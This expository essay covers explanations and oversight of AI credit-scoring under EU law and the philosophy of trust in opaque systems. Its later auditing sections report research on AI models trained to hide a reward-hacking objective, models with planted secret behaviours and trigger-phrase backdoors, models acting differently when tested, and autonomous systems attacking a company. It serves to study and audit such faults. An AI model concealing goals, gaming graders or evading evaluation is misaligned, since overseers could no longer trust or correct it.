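The EU's AI Act classes most systems for assessing creditworthiness as high-risk. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system (usually its developer) to make it transparent enough for deployers, such as banks, to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups.

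Article 14 is about the people who oversee the system, which in the bank's case could be the loan officer. The system must come in a form that enables them, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly, with whatever interpretation tools are available
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or stop the system

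This list is demanding, since in experiments explanations have seldom helped people recognise wrong advice. Warning the loan officer about automation bias may not make her less prone to it. As a further safeguard, the Act requires providers to put their systems through a conformity assessment, a check against its requirements, before selling them.

The applicant receives none of the Article 13 information directly. If the instructions report that the program is less accurate for recent immigrants, only the bank learns this. According to the text in activeMind.legal's *Article 86*, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

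Article 86 is broader than the GDPR in that it also covers decisions a person makes based on the system's output. It applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Borrowers have such a right under the new Consumer Credit Directive. *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a post on the blog SmarterArticles, notes that this right requires only that automated processing be "involved" in the credit check.

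| | Which decisions | What the person can ask for | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Solely automated ones, including scores on which a lender draws strongly | Meaningful information about the logic involved | May 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing | An explanation, human intervention and a review | 20 November 2026 |
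| AI Act, Article 86 | Those based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | See below |

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amendment in July 2026 delayed them. According to the law firm DLA Piper, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III, which include those for credit, hiring and education. For systems that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

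The start date of Article 86 is less clear. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date of 2 August 2026, but the right concerns decisions based on high-risk systems, and the rules for those systems start later. If an applicant invokes the right before December 2027, the bank will probably object, so she would be safer relying on the other two rights.

### Do explanations help people challenge decisions?

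Most experiments on this subject ask people how fair a decision seems. In 2023, Yurrita and colleagues showed 267 people a loan scenario and varied whether it included an explanation, a human overseer and a way to contest the decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect. These findings concern people's impressions, which a bank could improve without making any decision fairer.

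Other studies have used systems known to be unfair. In 2019, Dodge and colleagues had people judge predictions of whether defendants would reoffend, some of them from a racially biased model. Explanations of single cases were better at exposing unequal treatment of different defendants, while explanations of the whole model tended to make people more confident that it was fair. An explanation of the whole model may therefore reassure people when it shouldn't.

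Goyal and colleagues' loan experiment is closer to the applicant's situation. Explanations helped people notice bias when the model used a protected characteristic directly, but not when it used something correlated with that characteristic. Telling people about the correlation helped. This fits the earlier evidence that people mostly find the faults they are looking for. An applicant will be suspicious if her letter lists "place of birth", but she may overlook "postcode" unless somebody has told her that most people in her postcode were born abroad.

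Participants in the last two studies also had an advantage over the applicant, because they saw several cases. None of the three studies measured whether people contested the wrong refusals and accepted the right ones, which would be the most direct test of what the Court of Justice wants explanations to achieve. Researchers could run such a test fairly easily by planting errors in some fictional refusals, varying the explanations and recording which refusals people appealed.

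Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, as do Freiesleben and colleagues. The applicant could enter her correct income, or change only her postcode, and see whether the result changes. This would help most with errors in her data. To find other problems, she would need a good idea of what to try, and neither paper tests how well people can do this.

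### Who can use the right

The best-known moral argument for a right to explanation comes from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. According to Huang and Grote, her 2022 paper bases the right on informed self-advocacy. People need to know how an institution makes decisions about them to effectively pursue their goals under its rules and object when it treats them wrongly.

One of her cases is Kyle Behm, whom employers rejected for low-skilled service jobs after a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, but he had earlier job reports showing that it had not affected his work. Once he knew that the test was the reason, he had grounds for a discrimination claim. The same explanation might have been useless to an applicant with the same score but no such reports.

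The main objection, which Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale made in 2017, is that people mostly lack the time, money and expertise to use individual rights over algorithms. Behm's case illustrates the problem. In Cathy O'Neil's account in *Weapons of Math Destruction*, he learns about the test from a friend who worked for one of the employers, and his father is a lawyer. Most rejected applicants have neither advantage. If Edwards and Veale are right, a right to explanation mainly helps people who were already well placed to defend themselves, and it lets institutions treat everyone else's silence as consent.

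The European cases strongly support this objection. CK had a final court decision in her favour in October 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced when the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. The German claimants were arguing about letters SCHUFA sent in 2023, and Rijo reports that they must now rewrite two of their requests because the court found them too vague.

Some people don't know whom to ask. Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026) describes an Italian woman who applied through a portal for a loan offered under the post office's BancoPosta brand, although the lender was Deutsche Bank. In January 2024, she complained to the data protection authority about how the bank had shared her financial details when it refused her. The authority decided her complaint in October 2026.

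Vredenburgh's argument partly holds, because people can get help advocating for themselves. She allows for experts who help people interpret what they receive. In 2024, Karusala and colleagues published a study of people seeking land titles in rural India and affordable housing in American cities. They found serious barriers to contesting decisions, which people often overcame with help from lawyers or charity workers. The GDPR lets non-profit organisations bring complaints for the people they represent. A consumer group with many complaints can also notice patterns that no single customer would see.

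One person's case can also help people who never complain. CK's dispute over €10 a month ended Austria's blanket exception for trade secrets and gave everyone in the EU a clearer right. But CK had to be unusually persistent, and banks shouldn't be able to rely on customers giving up.

Authorities can act on a scale that individuals can't. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million for unlawful automated decisions and for giving people too little information about profiling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. An authority can also demand records about thousands of people and look for group differences that can't be seen in one person's letter. But the authority can't know that an applicant was on parental leave last year, and she may never think to mention it unless she sees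 what the bank has on file.

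## Whether trust in a system requires understanding it

Most people who hear that a data protection authority has examined a bank's program could not follow the examination, so they can only believe or doubt the authority's conclusion. The loan officer is in much the same position when her bank tells her that the program has passed its tests.

When a bank's loan officer relies on a program without understanding it, three questions arise that are easy to confuse. The first is whether the officer is justified in believing the program when it predicts that an applicant will default. The second is whether the bank's refusal to lend is legitimate, meaning that the bank is entitled to decide about people in this way. The third is whether the bank respects the applicant's autonomy, meaning her ability to make up her own mind and direct her own life. A long record of correct predictions might answer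 the first question but not the other two.

### Believing without the evidence

Hardwig argues in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that it is often rational to believe an expert without having the evidence oneself. Epistemic dependence means basing a belief on what someone else knows. For example, Hardwig believes that smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence. He could imagine investigating any one of his beliefs, but life is too short to investigate all of them.

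Hardwig describes a layperson, B, who has good reasons to believe that an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, *p*. B's reasons are about A, for example that A has spent years studying the subject. B may have done none of the research, may lack the talent for it, and may be unable to judge or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig thinks B's belief in *p* can still be rational. Otherwise, he argues, people would become less rational as their society learned more, since each person can check only a little of what it knows.

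Experts depend on one another too. Hardwig reproduces the first page of a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues arrived at a particular number in it.

He concludes that where there are experts on a question, a layperson should usually not make up their own mind. B can raise objections, but only people with A's training can tell whether the objections are any good. B may refuse to defer if there is reason to think A is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. If the experts disagree, B may have to suspend judgement.

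A chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has the evidence. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025) mentions Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for more than 20 years without any medical qualifications. Her patients very likely trusted her, but she lacked the training they were relying on.

Hardwig claims that B has evidence only about A, not for *p* itself. Almassi (2007) objects in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* that a good reason to think A has good reasons to believe *p* is already evidence for *p*. The disagreement matters little here, because on either view B's reasons don't support *p* if A has none.

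### A program in the expert's place

Suppose the program is A, the officer is B, and *p* is the claim that the applicant will default. Hardwig's argument requires B to have good reasons to believe that A is competent. The officer can meet that requirement if she knows that the program did well in proper tests.

The argument also requires A to have good reasons for *p*, which is more doubtful. The program has calculated a score from the applicant's details, but it hasn't looked into her circumstances and can't judge whether an objection is sound.

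The chain also ends with people who have no evidence about this applicant. They tested the program and know that its scores are usually right, but they have never seen her application. The company that sells the program has an interest in the test results, even though the program itself has no motive to lie.

The argument works better if *p* is instead the claim that the program's high-risk scores are usually right, and A stands for the people who tested the program. The officer then relies on human experts in the ordinary way and draws her own conclusion about the applicant from what they tell her. That last step assumes that a reliable source can justify a belief even when nobody understands how the source works.

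### Computational reliabilism

Process reliabilism, a theory in epistemology that Alvin Goldman developed in the 1970s, supports this assumption. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, so people can be justified in believing what they see without knowing how the retina works.

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek applied the idea to computer simulations and called it computational reliabilism. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, list the four sources of evidence that they proposed: verification and validation, tests of robustness, a history of successes and failures, and expert knowledge. Durán (2026), in *Beyond Transparency*, extends the theory to machine learning and sorts such evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". For the loan program, they might include:

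- technical performance, such as how well its predictions match what past borrowers did
- scientific practice, such as whether its inputs and categories fit what economists know about default
- scrutiny by a wider community, such as attempts by outside researchers to replicate its results

These indicators justify belief by showing how the program tends to behave, including with applicants it has never scored. Durán stresses that accuracy alone is not enough. His main example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 ID photos to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a common performance measure. Durán reads this as getting about 95% of the faces right, but the measure is strictly the chance that the network scores a random photo of a criminal higher than a random photo of a non-criminal. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network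 on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence that the original result was not due to overfitting.

The network performed well technically but failed on scientific practice. Who counts as a criminal depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connected facial features to either. Durán adds that examining the network's inner workings would not have justified its verdicts. This is true, but examining them might have helped show that the verdicts were unjustified. Someone who learned that the network relied on the curve of the mouth would have had good reason to doubt it.

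The third type of indicator matters when a system makes a new suggestion. Researchers used the AI system BenevolentAI to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Other scientists warned that the drug could weaken some patients' defences against viruses, and the researchers largely accepted this limitation. Outsiders could debate the suggestion without working out how the software had arrived at it.

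Durán admits that the theory doesn't settle how to weigh the indicators when they conflict. Two competent assessors could therefore disagree about the same program, for instance if it predicts defaults very well from inputs no economist can make sense of.

In an earlier paper, Durán and Karin Jongsma also argued that explanation tools can't replace this sort of evidence. Someone has to justify the claim that a heatmap shows how a model works, and a second tool used to do so would need justifying as well. Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, replies that this regress can stop, because some methods correctly describe part of a model's behaviour. He is right about counterfactuals, which are easy to check with access to the model. His other example, heatmaps, is less convincing, since some kinds failed the tests with randomised networks.

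### Who can assess the indicators

If process reliabilism is right, the loan officer could be justified in believing a score without knowing anything about the tests, as long as the program is reliable. But this doesn't help an officer decide whether to believe the score. Schmidt and Blatt argue that responsible people need reasons they can give to themselves and others.

Most people can't assess the indicators directly. Checking the program against past loans takes data and statistical training, and judging its inputs takes knowledge of lending. Schmidt and Blatt conclude that users and affected people usually need institutions that certify systems on their behalf. The certifiers need some transparency about the system, including its main components, the important design choices and the problems its developers expect. Computational reliabilism thus leads back to Hardwig's chain of experts,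 and to the problem of how an outsider can tell which experts to believe.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that reliability belongs to a person and a system together. They describe a robot that maps radiation for the police. The map is designed for radiation from solid objects, so an officer who doesn't know this could misread it in a contaminated laboratory, while an officer who does could use the same map to form true beliefs. Officers need to understand when the map works, but not how the software calculates it.

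How reliable a system has to be depends on what is at stake. Schmidt and Blatt use a well-known example about someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays and puts off depositing a cheque. That memory may be good enough if a late deposit would lead to a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. Some philosophers deny that stakes affect whether a belief is justified, but they could still agree that people should check a belief more carefully before acting on it when the stakes are high.

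### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they are still uncertain how it works. The philosopher Alex John London argues from such cases that doctors already rely on treatments they can't explain. He thinks people should judge AI systems as they judge treatments, by whether careful trials show that they work. Believing they understood a treatment has even misled doctors, who have harmed patients by relying on plausible but false theories.

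Buijsman replies that a treatment differs from a decision. A doctor may not know how lithium works, but she can explain why she chose it for a patient. Unlike a drug, an AI system that makes or supports diagnoses is used to reach the decision, and people ordinarily expect reasons for a diagnosis.

The reply shows that the analogy is imperfect, but London's main point still holds as a claim about belief. The doctor may prescribe lithium simply because it helped similar patients in trials. A loan officer could give the same kind of reason for believing the program's output, and it would be a good reason if the trials were good.

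The comparison also sets a higher standard than most AI systems meet. A drug trial measures whether patients who take the drug do better than those who don't, while a test of the loan program against old records measures only whether its predictions were right. To copy the drug trial, the bank would have to compare decisions officers made with and without the program.

### Single cases and changed conditions

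Reliability is a property of many outputs, while the officer has to judge one. Suppose the program is right about 98% of applicants with ordinary financial records, who make up 90% of the total, and about 68% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.98 + 0.1 \times 0.68 = 0.95$$

If the applicant has an unusual record, the bank's claim of 95% accuracy is true but gives the officer far too much confidence.

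Buijsman thinks an explanation might help here. He expects the philosopher Maya Krishnan to point out that software can flag unusual cases, since she argues that many of the goals of explanation can be met in other ways. But the flag doesn't distinguish unusual cases the model handles sensibly from those it gets badly wrong. He concedes that whether people spot more mistakes when they understand the reasons is partly an empirical question. The experiments suggest that they often don't. The bank could give the officer better information by reporting the program's accuracy separately for applicants with unusual records, although there will always be smaller groups it hasn't tested.

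Changed conditions are a more serious problem. Durán describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It was reportedly successful in the United States, though journalists found that many claims about it were exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' judgement. Durán concludes that a system may be reliable only locally.

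Sometimes using a system changes the conditions that made it accurate. Durán mentions a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. This fitted the data because these patients had received different care from others, which kept their risk low. If a hospital used the prediction to send them home, they would lose that care. Testing the model again on old records would not reveal the problem, but a doctor who saw that asthma lowered the model's risk estimate would probably ask why.

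So understanding a system can sometimes reveal that evidence of its reliability no longer applies. The loan officer doesn't need this understanding herself, because a tester who understood what the program relied on could warn her that it had learned from borrowers in a period of low unemployment.

### People who can answer for their claims

Trust often involves more than expecting good performance. Durán and Pozzi point out that we expect doctors to be competent and to act in our interest, and may feel betrayed if they don't. If a car won't start, we can only be disappointed.

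Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that science depends on this fuller kind of trust. Scientists can't check everything their colleagues do, so they have to trust them to follow accepted procedures and to make acceptable choices about values, such as which risks are worth taking. When scientists use an instrument they don't understand, they trust the people who built it and understand it.

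Koskinen thinks many AI systems break this arrangement because their calculations are too fast and complex for anyone to grasp. The system can't take responsibility, and nobody else can take full, informed responsibility for what happens inside it. She describes a printed patch that makes image classifiers label a picture as a toaster, whatever else is in it. Its designers had a theory about why it worked, but the reason is not entirely clear. She thinks computational reliabilism captures how scientists use such systems but ignores who is responsible for them.

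Peters replies in *Living with Uncertainty* that Koskinen's standard would rule out trusting people too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan and cite her training and past accuracy. But she can't know everything that influenced her, because human minds are opaque as well. Developers can also answer for their systems, since they choose the training data, test the results and correct faults. Peters adds that trust comes in degrees, so science that uses AI might deserve somewhat less trust, but still some.

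Koskinen had answered an earlier version of this argument. She said that scientists must be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind an individual classification, and that explainable AI doesn't let them check whether the system's choices were acceptable. She accepted that developers can be morally responsible for a tool without being able to take informed responsibility for how it works.

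Peters is right that full transparency is too much to ask. But he is too confident that LIME and SHAP let developers assess whether race or gender unduly affected an output, since a model can discriminate through a proxy such as a postcode. His other recommendation, changing inputs and observing the effect, is sounder. Koskinen still has a point about choices that nobody made. If the loan program treats a gap in employment as a bad sign, the bank can answer for using the program and for investigating complaints, but it can't say why the gap should count against the applicant unless somebody works out what the gap stands for.

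### Explanation as a search

*Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) argues that explanation can fail even between honest, motivated people who communicate perfectly. In the paper's model, the explainer knows a network of concepts and has to find one the listener shares, then build a path from it to the concept the listener lacks. For example, an engineer could explain a model that combines many decision trees by comparing it to seeking second opinions, which a doctor already understands. But the engineer might not think of this comparison in time.

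The explainer tries one concept after another, without knowing which ones the listener shares. In the simplest version, every concept connects directly to every other. If the explainer has $N_R$ concepts and shares $N_K$ of them with the listener, the expected number of attempts is

$$E(T) = \frac{N_R}{N_K + 1}$$

With 300 concepts, it takes about 27 attempts on average if they share ten and 100 attempts if they share two.

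Each attempt takes effort, and each failure suggests that they have less in common than they hoped. Suppose they at first consider every amount of overlap equally likely. The chance that the next attempt will succeed is then one half at first, one third after one failure and one quarter after two. If a successful explanation is worth ten times the effort of an attempt, another attempt is no longer worthwhile after nine failures, when the chance is one in eleven. They may therefore give up even though the next attempt would have found a concept they share.

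This shows that shared knowledge doesn't guarantee a successful explanation within a limited time. In the model, an explainer who kept going would always succeed if there were any overlap in knowledge, so the result doesn't show that the explanation was impossible, though the paper sometimes says it was. The listener in the model also can't say "I know how mortgages work", which could save many attempts in real life.

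Truong and colleagues also conclude that explaining is harder for more knowledgeable explainers, but this follows only if the number of shared concepts stays the same. If an explainer knows 600 concepts instead of 300 and shares 20 instead of ten, the expected number of attempts rises only from about 27 to 29. A language model trained on a wide range of text might share more concepts with a doctor than a specialist engineer does, though it could still choose a poor starting point.

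Truong and colleagues acknowledge that when explanation fails, people can reject a system's output instead of trusting it. Their model doesn't include whether the system is right, so it gives no reason to think that trust would be justified. They recommend that AI systems earn trust through track records that others can verify, which is close to what computational reliabilism requires. They also warn that people who accept a claim on trust are less able to adapt it or pass it on.

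### Whether the decision is legitimate

If two banks used equally accurate programs to score applicants, but only one could tell applicants why it refused them, officers at both banks would have equally good grounds for believing the scores. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, argues that there are reasons to require explanations in addition to accuracy. Some concern outcomes, such as better decisions, and others come from procedural justice, the idea that people are owed a fair procedure as well as a good result.

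The philosopher Scott Robbins, whose argument Buijsman discusses in the earlier paper, holds that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its effects on others. People have to explain hitting someone, for example, but not craving Chinese food. Robbins also argues that requiring explanations would make machine learning pointless, because anyone able to judge whether a model's reasons were acceptable could write those reasons into an ordinary program. Buijsman answers that people can often recognise good reasons without being able to write them down as rules, just as most of us can tell a good driver from a bad one but couldn't program a car to drive.

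A bank can show that it was correct to refuse a loan by showing that the applicant's debts make the loan a bad risk, even if its program ignored those debts. The bank might claim that this is all it needs to show. But if the program refused her because of her address, the bank has treated her by a rule that it hasn't disclosed and might be unable to defend. European law already gives her some right to learn how the procedure was actually applied to her.

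Buijsman thinks banks and hospitals can still use opaque systems, but he would avoid uses in which AI largely replaces the decision and people only check its outputs. In other roles, he thinks an opaque system can support even a high-risk decision that people can still explain. For instance, a program could flag a payslip as possibly altered, and a bank officer could phone the employer to check. If the employer confirmed the alteration, she could fully explain the refusal to the applicant without knowing why the program had flagged the payslip.

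### Autonomy

Hardwig believes that deferring to experts undermines people's intellectual autonomy, and that rational people should accept this. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues instead that believing something on authority is compatible with autonomy and even follows from it, because people who govern themselves conscientiously will sometimes see that they should believe someone else.

On Zagzebski's view, a loan officer can rely on a program autonomously without understanding its calculations, if she has considered how well it works and remains free to reject its advice. An officer whose manager punishes her for overriding it is less autonomous, even if the program is just as accurate.

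Unlike a patient prescribed lithium, the loan applicant never chose to rely on the program. The patient can read about the trials, weigh the side effects and refuse the drug without knowing how it works. The applicant can't refuse the program without giving up the loan, and its reliability mainly benefits the bank. A certificate that the program is 95% accurate might give her good reason to believe that the decision to reject her was correct, but she still wouldn't know whether to pay off a debt, correct her file or try another bank.

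## How experts evaluate AI systems on behalf of others

Suppose the bank asks an auditing firm to examine its loan program, so that the officer and the applicant don't have to. The auditors and the bank first agree on what to examine. "The program is fair" is too vague to test, so they settle on the narrower claim that changing only an applicant's place of birth never moves her score by more than 0.05. Next they negotiate access. The bank might only let the auditors submit made-up applications, or it might also show them the program's parameters, training data and developers' emails. The auditors run their tests, inspect the program's internals if the agreement allows it, and write a report. Someone with authority over the program then has to act on the report.

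An audit can fail at any of these steps even if the auditors do everything else well. If it covers only place of birth, it won't find a bias against certain postcodes, and a damning report changes nothing if the bank can ignore it. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models covertly work against their developers, wants to base the scope of audits on specific claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state why it thinks its models are safe and that outsiders try to verify or falsify each claim. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the audit may not cover a fault that nobody made a claim about.

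### What each level of access can reveal

Access ranges from typing in questions to sitting in the developer's office. For the loan program, the levels might work like this:

| What the auditors can use | What they could find | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | The score changes when they change the place of birth | A reaction to some input they never thought to try |
| Outputs and later outcomes | The program is wrong more often about recent immigrants | Why it is wrong about them |
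| Parameters and training data | The program gives weight to a field that was blank in every test | How loan officers use the scores |
| Staff and documents | The developer ran an unfavourable test and left it out of the brochure | Anything nobody wrote down or mentions |

Experts with deeper access still need the simpler kinds. Someone who has read every parameter, for example, needs repayment records to find out how often the program is wrong.

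Outsiders used to test the most advanced AI models mostly in their finished form, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons this is not enough. Companies use new models internally, often long before the public gets them, and some of the worst accidents could happen then. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where it runs a model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Earlier in 2026, autonomous systems at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

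Documents can reveal what a company believes about its own systems. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators.

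METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models covered by the report posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Someone who could only question the models could not have learned how close Anthropic thought they were to that threshold.

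### What a clean test proves

Suppose the auditors submit 3,000 pairs of applications that are identical except for place of birth, and no pair of scores differs by more than 0.05. If the true failure rate is $p$ and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/3000} \approx 0.001$$

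If the program failed on more than 0.1% of such pairs, the auditors would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. With $n$ clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly $3/n$. A bound of 0.1% is reassuring for a fault that denies one applicant a loan, though a bank that scores 200,000 people a year could still fail 200 of them. For a fault that could cause a disaster, a bound of one in a million might be more appropriate, which would take about three million clean tests.

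The bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. If every pair described someone with a salary, the result puts no limit on failures among the self-employed. If 5% of real applicants are self-employed, the overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 1 \approx 5.1\%$$

The number of tests can also mislead. Suppose the auditors wrote only 30 pairs and made 100 trivial variations of each, such as by changing the surnames, and the program treats all the variations of a pair alike. They have run only 30 independent tests, and the bound is about 9.5%.

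The auditors also have to recognise failures. This is easy when they are comparing two numbers, but harder when they are judging a chatbot's medical advice. If the person or program that grades the answers misses half of the failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 0.2%. So when an evaluator reports 3,000 tests without a failure, the most useful questions are where the tests came from and who graded them.

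### How outsiders found the fault in the sepsis model

Outsiders can learn a lot about an AI system without seeing its internals. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with what later happened to the patients. The model was supposed to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but it missed most cases. The researchers needed only the scores and the medical records, and their hospital already had both.

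The model raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays but caught only 843 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis. Doctors had already noticed most of the patients it caught, which made it even less useful. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time.

Epic had reported in its documents that the model would give a patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it 76% to 83% of the time. Wong and colleagues found 63%. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, as Epic expected customers to do. If that explains the gap, every hospital has reason to run its own test, since Epic's figures didn't hold at this one.

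Kamran and colleagues (2024) got closer to the cause in a later study at the same hospital system. They repeated the comparison, limiting the scores to earlier and earlier parts of each patient's stay. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time with scores from the whole stay, 62% with scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% with scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors were already worried. Reading its formula might have suggested this sooner, but the researchers found it from the outputs by choosing a good comparison.

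The method depends on having outcomes to compare with. The bank will know within a few years which borrowers defaulted, but it will never know whether the people it refused would have repaid. And nobody can wait to see how often an AI model causes a catastrophe. Evaluators therefore have a stronger reason to examine a system's internal workings when they are looking for faults like these.

### The auditing game

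Anthropic planted a hidden fault in a language model to test whether specialists could find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that grade a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks and to avoid admitting it. The model also exploited quirks that it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned the general aim of getting high scores.

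Four teams had three days to find out what was wrong with a model. Three teams had access to its parameters and training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth team could only question the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data, tried to prompt the model into showing the problem, and used sparse autoencoders. These tools break down a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features, many of which people can recognise as a topic or an idea.

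This is encouraging evidence that experts with enough access can find a fault nobody has described to them. But only one team had limited access, so its failure could have been bad luck. The other teams could see inside the model and also had its training data, which contained documents describing the quirks, so the game can't show how much each helped. All four teams also knew there was something to find, whereas an auditor of an ordinary model doesn't know that and has to decide when to stop looking.

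Later in 2025, Anthropic gave the same puzzle to AI agents. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and combining the findings of many agents raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (2026) tests auditing tools on a larger scale, using 56 models that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as secretly favouring a particular country. The models don't reveal these behaviours when asked directly. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools so that the tools can be compared. Tools for looking inside the models helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that used only the models' outputs. The most effective ones had other language models write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation.

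Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did not help the agent find more faults. The agent may have misread their results or failed to follow them up, much as data scientists did with charts in earlier experiments. It also had more success with models that had learned their behaviour from documents than with models that had learned it from examples. The 2025 game relied heavily on planted documents, so its puzzle was probably one of the easier kind.

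These findings suggest that an auditor who asks for a model's parameters should be able to explain how they will use them, though the results don't show that internal access is useless.

### Whether good predictions are enough

Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* that for some faults, no amount of testing on sample data can replace inspecting the model. They prove this by constructing two models that cannot be told apart by their results.

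For the loan program, the construction could go as follows. The application form has a field $v$ that is 1 if the applicant applied at a self-service kiosk and 0 otherwise. The bank hasn't installed any kiosks yet, so $v$ is 0 in every record the auditors have. One program, with score $s$, ignores the field. The other has the score

$$s'(x) = s(x) + W\,v(x)$$

where $W$ is a large number. On all existing records, $W\,v(x)$ is 0 and the two programs give identical scores. Their accuracy is therefore identical, and so is every other statistic that anyone can calculate from the records, the scores and the outcomes. Any test based on these would flag the bad program exactly as often as it flagged the good one. When the bank installs kiosks, the second program starts refusing people for using them.

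An auditor who measures how sensitive each program is to each input will see the difference immediately, because one gives the kiosk field a weight of zero and the other gives it a weight of $W$. Shakhovska and colleagues call this inspection "explanation certification". They also prove a version for fields that are almost always blank, where the statistics differ by only a tiny amount.

The researchers checked the result on constructed models, where the bad model's accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.41 once the unused input became active. They also planted a trigger phrase in a small language model that predicted which Telegram messages people would forward widely. On messages without the phrase, one standard check of the model's predictions gave the same result as before. When they added the phrase, the model gave the planted answer 99% of the time, compared with 39% for a model without the planted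 fault.

The theorem is correct, but it applies only to auditors limited to records that somebody has already collected. Auditors who can submit their own applications could type 1 into the kiosk field, and trying every field on a 20-field form takes minutes. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that outsiders without access to a system's internals cannot certify it against such faults before deployment. This seems too strong for the loan program, but it is much more convincing for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, which is too many to try.

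Measuring sensitivity can also miss problems. Suppose the bad program adds an extra term, $W\,v_1 v_2$, which equals $W$ only when two unused fields are both 1. On every existing record both fields are 0, and changing either one slightly has no effect, so a sensitivity measurement on those records would miss the term. Someone reading the formula would notice it, but nobody can read a large neural network that way. The certificate also compares the model's sensitivities with those of a trusted reference, which the auditors of a new system may not have.

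Even if the argument fully succeeds, it supports giving specialists access to the model but not giving explanations to applicants, because Shakhovska and colleagues want to certify a list of sensitivities that an expert compares with another list. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, also see a role for explanation methods in auditing, but warn that explanations can be illusory and need rigorous validation themselves.

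### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. So it lets evaluators see the material and has them publish their conclusions, which the public is to rely on without seeing all the evidence.

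Anthropic began with METR in October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories, and it decides what falls into them.

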